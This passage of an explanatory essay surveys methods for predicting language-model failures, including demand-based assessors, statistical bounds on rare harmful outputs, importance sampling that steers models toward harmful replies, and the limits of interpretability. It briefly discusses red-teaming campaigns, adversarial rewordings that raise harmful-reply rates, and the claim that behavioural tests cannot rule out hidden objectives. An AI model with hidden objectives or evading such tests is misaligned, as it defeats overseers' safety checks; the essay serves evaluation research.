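The comparison also suggests a reason for the failure, which someone can check by simplifying the logic and leaving the rest unchanged. For their main forecasts, however, Zhou and colleagues instead trained an assessor for each model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged). Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess (75% for a question with four options), but not the ability profile. The results therefore support the ratings as descriptors, but they do not directly test whether a gap between demand and ability predicts success.

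### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two others that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of training, and finally on whole benchmarks left out of training. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

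| Test | Measure | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.047 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.121 | 0.114 |

On familiar tasks the ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but they were better calibrated and faster to train. Training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor for each model, instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Rating the questions is an additional step, but it only has to be done once. On new benchmarks the ratings were better at both ranking and calibration, while word embeddings did worse than guessing.

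Even the embeddings did far better on familiar tasks than most of the assessors in PredictaBoard, probably because the 63 tasks differ widely in difficulty, so an assessor gains a lot just by recognising which task a question comes from. This helps less on MMLU-Pro, which is a single benchmark. An AUROC of 0.84 across many tasks may therefore overstate how well an assessor can tell hard questions from easy ones within a single task.

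The decline on new benchmarks varied by model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826. For o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues give two explanations. The benchmarks cover different combinations of demands, so leaving one out creates a gap in the training data, and there were too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. They expect that with better coverage the assessor would be as accurate on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they have not shown this. The lack of hard questions gets worse as models improve, because a model that answers almost everything correctly leaves few failures for the assessor to learn from. They propose dividing the questions now rated 5 or more into levels from 5 to 10.

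GPT-4o produced the ratings and was also the most predictable of the 15 models, so the ratings may reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. The effect is probably small, because Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable, with an AUROC of 0.870 on familiar tasks and 0.818 on new benchmarks.

All these figures come from the March 2025 preprint. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published work, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B do on new tasks. The closest number in the preprint is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are right, and this figure is for familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC for new tasks is 0.85.

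The new benchmarks also resembled the old ones in some respects, because the team kept only questions with an objective answer that another model can grade. It excluded tasks that call for long texts or have several valid answers, so good forecasts on these benchmarks are weak evidence that forecasts would also be good for open-ended conversations.

### How well people predict failures

Most decisions about where to use a language model still rest on someone's impression of what it can do. Several studies summarised by Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that these impressions are unreliable. In a 2024 test by Carlini, people predicted whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly only slightly better than chance. Vafa and colleagues found in the same year that people who had seen a model do well then expected too much of it, and that when the stakes were high, this was worse with larger models.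 Explanations don't seem to help much. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's explanation of a statement could not reliably tell whether the statement was true, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated.

One plausible reason is that people judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who can solve university mathematics problems can also do basic arithmetic, but a language model that solves them may not be able to. These studies involve older models, and people may have become better at predicting models since. The studies also do not show that assessors predict better than people, because they did not have both forecast the same questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest such a comparison for future work.

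### Workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which mental abilities matter most in their own work. They did not ask the employees to judge AI, on the theory that people know their jobs better than they know AI systems. Separately, they measured six AI systems with rated benchmark questions, following the approach of Zhou and colleagues but with a different set of 18 abilities, including kinds of memory and the control of attention. When a new model comes out, only the AI measurements have to be repeated.

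The drawback of this convenient method is that the employees rated how much each ability matters compared with the others, not the level the work demands. Suppose a job depends 90% on language and 10% on spatial reasoning, and a system has abilities of 4.5 and 1. A weighted average gives 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.15, which looks excellent. But if every assignment includes a floor plan that requires spatial reasoning at level 3, the system will fail most of them. Rating real work samples on the demand scales would reveal this, but Prunty and colleagues point out that suitable collections of samples do not exist for most jobs. They offer their scores as a way to choose what to try first, and still recommend a trial.

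The AI systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families, so a company might learn more from checking which abilities a job needs than from comparing suppliers.

### Is ability a stable property?

A forecast from an ability profile assumes that the ability belongs to the system and carries over to new settings. Zhou and colleagues argue for this with a thought experiment. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions used for its ability curve correctly. If someone repeated the 699 hardest 500 times each, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This shows that the ability score doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, but other questions with the same rating may still be harder or easier for the model. The weaker forecasts on new benchmarks suggest that difficulty does sometimes differ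 in this way, although gaps in the training data could also explain the decline.

The method can handle a model that is stronger in some abilities than in others, because it scores each ability separately. Uneven performance within a single scale is harder to handle. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which success on difficult questions did not guarantee success on easy ones from the same field. In such a field, a curve that falls smoothly as demand rises can fit the average and still be wrong about particular kinds of question. The scales also differ in how well they predict success. The curves for attention were steep, so a model's ability there separates likely successes from likely failures. The curves for knowledge of social sciences were much flatter, so the level of demand was a weaker predictor of the outcome.

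Changes in how people use a model are a more serious problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which small changes to a prompt led to very different results. Zhou and colleagues tested two old models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, which had not been trained to follow instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering it. The models' low ability scores partly reflect this repetition, and a different prompt format might have raised them. The team ran o1 at its "low" setting for reasoning effort, so o1's profile describes the model at that setting.

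Tools can change a profile as well. A calculator would probably raise a model's measured ability in quantitative reasoning but not in modelling other minds. A search engine might help with obscure facts but introduce mistakes from unreliable pages. The safest course is to treat each combination of model, instructions and tools as a separate system and measure it again. The question ratings can stay the same, and a smaller set that Zhou and colleagues selected gave nearly the same profiles as the full one, so measuring again need not take much work.

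## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

An assessor learns from recorded failures, so it is of little use for a failure that no test has produced. A clean test record does still limit how common such failures can be. Suppose an assistant passes n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

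(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests the bound is 0.99%, so the tests can't rule out about 100,000 failures in ten million similar uses, though the true number may be zero. The assistant would have to pass about 30 million tests to lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses.

### How far current tests fall short

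Kaur uses the same arithmetic to calculate required test sizes. The table shows how many tests are needed for a system with a given failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| True failure rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these numbers with the sizes of eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough for a rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000.

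A second formula gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose the failure rate is either p or some fraction r of p. A clean result on n tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

With the 520 prompts of AdvBench and r = ½, Λ is 0.07 when p is 1 in 100, so the odds fall about fourteenfold. When p is 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77 and the odds fall by only about 23%. Reducing the odds to a fraction τ of their original value takes roughly −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) tests. With 100,000 tests, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

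These figures assume independent tests, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. If each family has m prompts and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent tests, which is no longer enough even for a rate of 1 in 100.

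Skilled red-teaming can be more informative than a fixed benchmark. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would expose 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much when p is 1 in 1,000. To measure how often a campaign exposes unsafe systems, a laboratory has to run it on a model known to have the problem, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the result.

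### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. The overall failure rate combines this randomness with the frequency of each input:

P(failure) = Σ P(input) × P(failure | input)

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every input carries that risk, or that one input in 10,000 fails every time. Testing each input repeatedly, rather than once, can distinguish these cases.

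In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the team instead randomly sampled 10,000 of its replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

An automatic judge scored the replies, and there were so many that even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. But the judge actually used flagged replies to only 17.9% of the requests when the model was Olmo-3-7B, so it probably flagged far fewer than one in 10,000 harmless replies.

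The risk also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one input therefore doesn't give the failure rate for its topic.

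### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the difference. If an outcome x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the substitute, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failures among n draws

In this invented example, a model has two ways to fail, and its true failure rate is 0.1%:

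| Reply | Original model | Good substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Failure A | 0.08% | 40% | 49.9% |
| Failure B | 0.02% | 10% | 0.1% |

With the good substitute, both failures have a weight of 0.002. If 50 of 100 draws are failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, and its typical error is a tenth of that. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws to be as precise.

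With the poor substitute, a run of 100 draws usually contains about 50 cases of A and none of B, so the estimate is 0.08%. B appears in about one run in ten, and a single case, which has a weight of 0.2, raises the estimate to 0.28%. The average over many runs is correct, but most runs give an estimate that is too low. If the substitute could never produce B, the estimate would stay too low however many draws we took.

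*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in language models. Pushing a model hard towards the rare event can concentrate probability on a few easily found ways of reaching it, which makes estimates highly variable.

Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of the model as the substitute. They shift its activations to make harmful replies more common, and can blend its token probabilities with the original model's so that no possible reply is ruled out. They report that, for a fixed request, the method can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and that its estimates agree with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

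There is little evidence at the low end of that range. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which would contain one harmful reply on average if the true probability were 1 in 10,000. The team also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no harmful reply. The figure of 1 in a million for Phi-4 is far too low to check against these reference values.

The method of Angell and colleagues did less well in a later comparison. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each. The average estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, while those from Liu and colleagues' own method were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. These are averages over only five runs, and the reference value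 for the last category is based on about 25 harmful replies.

The method draws every token from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished replies by the model's activations or by how harmful they are so far, and gives each group about the same number of copies. The copies in each group split the group's total weight. For example, if a group's only reply has a weight of 1/100 and becomes four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/400. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies, and it is correct on average however the replies are grouped.

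A method that is correct on average can still be far off in a single run. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000 and each run used 14,336 samples. The standard deviation of the estimates between runs was larger than the rate itself for every method compared. It was 2.0 in 100,000 for one of the best versions of the new method and 3.7 in 100,000 for the method of Angell and colleagues, and it would have been 2.9 in 100,000 for plain sampling.

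Substitutes also work only for the failure they were built for. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story, the true rate rose to 2.9 in 10,000. The method of Angell and colleagues, reusing the old samples, gave an estimate of 1.2 in 10,000 because its substitute had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as toxic. Three of the four versions of the new method stayed within about 2% of the true rate.

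### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling can estimate the risk of one query, but a developer may want to know the worst risk among 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from the trend among the riskiest queries tested. They first estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

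ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. An equivalent statement is that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the risk exceeded by one query in 100 is 1 in 10,000, and the risk exceeded by one query in 1,000 is 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at that rate:

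| Riskiest query among | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

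To save computation, that experiment used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that the trend among the riskiest tested queries continues. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a kind on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 might be 2%. But 100,000 queries would contain two of them on average, and the worst risk would then be 100%.

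Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, always with queries from the same source. They point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their reworded requests, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the forecast was closely related to requests in the data used to make the forecast.

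### Extending the distribution of activations

Both approaches described so far estimate the risk from the system's replies. One could instead record numbers inside the network, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how often they would reach values that cause a failure. This does not require finding a failing input.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made the first systematic comparison of this approach with importance sampling. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, which always output the token with the highest score, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently at random from eight sources, such as Spanish text or Python code.

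For each source and model, the 256 target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, estimated from a reference run of about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the target token.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the target token. The simplest activation method recorded the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then fitted a bell curve to the gaps. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target token has the highest score only when the gap reaches zero, five standard deviations above average. Under the bell curve, this happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, but the estimate depends on the shape assumed for the tail. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a heavier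 tail and, with the same mean and standard deviation, gives more than once in 2,000.

Another activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose each part is represented by a number, the model produces the target output when the two numbers add up to more than 10, and four inputs give the pairs (6, 3), (3, 5), (3, 1) and (0, 3). None of these pairs adds up to more than 10, but one of the 16 possible combinations does (6 + 5 = 11), so the estimated probability of the target output is 1 in 16. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, if a 6 never occurs together with a 5, the true probability in this example is zero.

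Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop activation methods, because finding an input that causes a failure can be infeasible. For example, a network might compute SHA-256, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives that output's probability. Some researchers go further and try to derive such probabilities from the weights without any sampling.

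### A re-evaluation in 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and range of probabilities, and criticised how Wu and Hilton had scored it. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The search methods often gave zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, since the methods are supposed to estimate them. Their own penalty is finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate.

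They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It draws activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates new ones at least as close, and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

Without the adjustment, the search methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in the 2024 comparison may be partly due to the adjustment. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the staged method because QLD tends to overestimate. Which method is better therefore depends on whether missing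 a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

The differences for the rarest tokens are uncertain because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in the reference run, so its "true" probability has a typical error of 48%. The staged method can also count activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates do not certify safety, and nobody has shown that the results hold for large models or natural conversations.

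### From the test distribution to real use

All these estimates hold only for a stated distribution of inputs, because the failure rate changes with the mix, as in the example of children's doses. A developer who knows how much the distribution can change can still set a limit. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test distribution, and the model responds to each input in the same way, then:

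P(failure in use) ≤ k × P(failure in test)

Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution so wide that it gives some probability to every input that might occur in use, but this makes k very large. If k is a million, even a test failure rate of 1 in a billion guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 1 in 1,000. If an attacker finds one input that always causes a failure and sends nothing else, the failure rate in use is 100%, however rare that input was in the test distribution.

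## When knowledge of a mechanism justifies extrapolation

Test results alone support predictions only for inputs that the tests represent. To predict further, someone needs a reason to think that whatever produced the behaviour in the tests will go on producing it elsewhere. The argument has three premises:

1. A certain mechanism produces the behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. The same mechanism operates on the new inputs.
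3. Nothing else on the new inputs overrides it.

If all three premises are true, the behaviour will continue. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise can be at least 70% sure of the conclusion, because the chances of error add up to at most 30%.

A hypothetical network reads a string of brackets, one bracket at a time, and reports whether it contains as many opening as closing brackets. It answers correctly on every test string, none of which has more than 40 brackets. Researchers find an activation that rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing one, so they expect the network to work on strings of 400 brackets too.

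To show that this running count produces the answers, researchers have to change the count and check the output. If they change the final count from 0 to 1, the network should switch its answer from "equal" to "unequal". Reading the count with a probe isn't enough, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. To show that the network also keeps this count on long strings, they can compare the activation with the true count on some of them.

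It is harder to show that nothing else interferes. Another part of the network might output "unequal" whenever a string has more than 40 brackets, even though the count is still correct. The researchers would have to check everything that feeds into the answer, or at least confirm on many long strings that the answer follows the count.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Biologists use the same argument when they extrapolate from animals to people. Relatedness alone is a poor guide. In *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) report that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also causes it in another only about 75% of the time.

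Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause liver cancer in rats, but studies did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get liver cancer more often. However, *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains that the exposed populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. An experiment on people would be unethical, so researchers needed to know whether people respond to aflatoxins like rats or like mice.

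The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this case in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers compared the steps by which aflatoxin causes cancer in mice, rats and people. Enzymes first turn aflatoxin into a reactive product in all three species, and they do so fastest in mice. Other enzymes then detoxify this product, and these are extremely effective in mice but not in rats or people. What remains binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers found in live rats and in human cells in the laboratory. Rats are therefore the better model for people. Someone who compared only the first step might have concluded that mice were at the greatest risk.

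Human cells also formed more of these bonds with DNA than rats did. Trott suggests that the effect in people may therefore be at least as large as in rats, but points out that the comparison is between human cells in a dish and live rats.

### The extrapolator's circle

Steel calls the main difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To extrapolate from rats to people, we have to know that the mechanism is similar enough in both. But if we already knew how the mechanism works in people, we wouldn't need to study rats.

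His reply is that we only have to compare the steps that are likely to differ, and can often do so near the end of the chain. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain of causes:

exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer

Suppose that people and animals are likely to differ only at Z and E, and that exposure can cause cancer only through E. If exposure changes E in people as it does in animals, the earlier steps must either work the same way or differ in ways that don't matter, so nobody has to examine X, A, Z or B in people. The evidence for the last step, from E to cancer, still comes from the animals.

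Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this does not escape the circle, because researchers compared the metabolic steps by studying human samples, and those human studies made the rat studies redundant. The claim of redundancy goes too far. They acknowledge that the study behind the choice of rats over mice used human blood samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. That study therefore could not show that cancer follows, but the rat studies could.

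Their more serious objection is that Steel's method works only if researchers have found every path to the outcome, and medicine has a poor record of doing so. Doctors expected antiarrhythmic drugs to save lives after a heart attack by suppressing extra heartbeats. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took one of two such drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest after ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

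Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable, because people had already been exposed and many had developed cancer. The aim was to explain an effect researchers could already observe. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is harder. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would work in another. The nets help only if people hang them over their beds, and some might use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the new region has ever had a net, existing statistics can't show what people would do. Researchers can still test the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people how they would use a net.

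### Mechanism of action in toxicity models

The fish equation fails on acrolein because the premise that no other cause overrides the mechanism is false. Acrolein can disturb cell membranes as unreactive chemicals do, but it kills fish at far lower concentrations by reacting with their proteins.

Chemists therefore consider a substance's mechanism of action when they judge whether it lies inside the equation's domain. A reactive group in its structure is good evidence that it lies outside, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that it lies inside. Allyl alcohol, for example, belongs to the alcohol family, but enzymes in the body convert it to acrolein, which is reactive.

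In medicine too, one false premise is enough to justify a warning, while reassurance requires all three to hold. Howick and colleagues describe benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors had reason to expect harm.

### What changes with neural networks

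A toxicologist has to infer most of what happens inside people from blood samples and cell cultures, but someone studying a neural network can read every weight, run any input, record every activation, and change an activation to see the effect. They can compare how a step in a mechanism works on familiar and new inputs just by running the network on both.

This access largely removes the practical obstacle behind the circle, but it strengthens the objection that knowing the mechanism is redundant, because anyone who can run a new input can look at the answer. Knowing the mechanism is still useful when there are too many inputs to run, when nobody knows them in advance, or when nobody can tell whether the answer is right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that interpretability tools are most needed where no other method can check the result, which also makes it hard to know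 how far to trust the tools. It proposes testing them on similar questions with known answers.

Knowing the bracket network's mechanism can reveal errors that random testing is likely to miss. There are about 10¹²⁰ strings of 400 brackets, too many to test. Suppose the weights show that the counting activation can't go above 100 or below −100. Someone who knows this can expose an error with a single string of 200 opening brackets followed by 200 closing ones. The count will rise to 100, stop there, and then fall to −100, so the network will wrongly answer "unequal". A random test of 1,000 strings would almost certainly miss the problem, because only about one in a million random strings ever takes the count that far from zero.

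Large language models rarely have such a clean mechanism. Researchers usually find a part that matters on some inputs and describe its function, but the description may not hold on other inputs.

### Partial descriptions, shared parts and backups

A part of a network can appear to do one job when it actually does another, because the test inputs never distinguish the two. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, all doctors are male and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, in which case the model is only translating the gender given in the text. This is Goodman's problem inside a network, and only sentences with female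 doctors or men in other jobs can show which of the two the neuron responds to.

A model's parts can also play different roles in different kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a feature found in chat conversations and linked to refusing harmful requests did not carry over to ordinary web text.

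Backup parts make interventions harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model partly compensate, to a degree that varies by input. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 3 points when the head is missing. Ablation then lowers the score by only 1 point, so the head looks unimportant. On new inputs where the backup does nothing, ablation would lower the score by 4 points.

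Disrupting a part can also make it seem more important to a behaviour than it is. When scientists temporarily silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, this disrupted the birds' singing at once, but singing recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits further along. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a part's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it computes. Extrapolation requires knowing the causal role, because that determines what the part will do with a new input.

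Different analyses of the same network can also give incompatible answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured the problem by analysing one model on one task in different defensible ways. The 7,561 results fell into nine classes, based on which layers were identified as responsible and how many parts were involved. Two results chosen at random belonged to different classes 73% of the time. The published counts imply that in about 42% of pairs, one result pointed to early layers and the other to late ones.

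Networks may still have stable mechanisms. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the parts implementing it changed. A prediction based on the algorithm may therefore be safer than one based on a particular attention head. But researchers often claim more than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to compare claims in interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. Four of these models rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as too strong, although agreement among the raters was only moderate.

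### Simplified descriptions on unfamiliar data

Almost every description of a large network leaves something out. The usual justification is that the simplified version behaves like the original on test data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, first posted in 2023) showed why this is not enough. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on code completion and on artificial tasks, including matching brackets. They simplified the models' internal representations, for example by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most, and compared the simplified versions with the originals.

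The simplified versions matched the original networks more closely on familiar data than on tests that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original network handled new cases better than its simplified version, and sometimes it did worse. When it did worse, someone relying on the simplified version would have expected the network to succeed where it failed.

A simplified description of a network can be accurate on test data but far less accurate on new inputs. Suppose a network's output is a + 3b, where a and b are activations. On the test data, a ranges from −5 to 5 and b from −0.01 to 0.01, so leaving out b changes the output by at most 0.03. If b reaches 4 on new inputs, the simplified output is wrong by 12.

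*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) turns this into a theorem. Suppose a simplified model's average loss is within ε of the true model's on familiar data, but is higher by δ on some rare kind of input. Its excess loss will be at least Δ if inputs of that kind make up this share of the new data:

λ = (Δ + ε)/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a share of 20% is enough for an excess loss of 0.09. The theorem shows that a harmful shift exists, but not how likely it is in practice. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) provides some evidence from two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. Descriptions built from feature dictionaries became less faithful on text from a different period or subject area, and on text designed to mislead the model.

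### Should interpretation count as evaluation?

Lee and colleagues argue that two models can get the same test scores in different ways, one by sound reasoning and the other by shortcuts that will fail later. They require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of the four families of methods they consider meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible.

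*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because they only measure outputs in the test environment. The paper also sets out three opposing views. The first is that tests are sufficient when developers combine them with a structured argument for safety, as in aviation and medical devices. The second is that interpretability is too immature for regulators to depend on. The third is that a probe or an ablation can give the same result every time without involving the part of the model that matters for safety, so regulators would replace one fragile assurance with another.

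The paper replies that tests are enough to support some claims, but not claims that something is absent. It proposes a pilot programme for mechanistic evidence. If the pilot can't make that evidence reproducible, the paper recommends that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

The more cautious authors also want this research to continue. Hu and colleagues argue that the field lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Lee and colleagues concede that present methods fall short, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight to give those methods now. The asymmetry from medicine suggests that a regulator can reasonably act on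 a fault like the limited bracket count once someone has confirmed it with an input, but that a developer who claims no such fault exists needs much stronger evidence.

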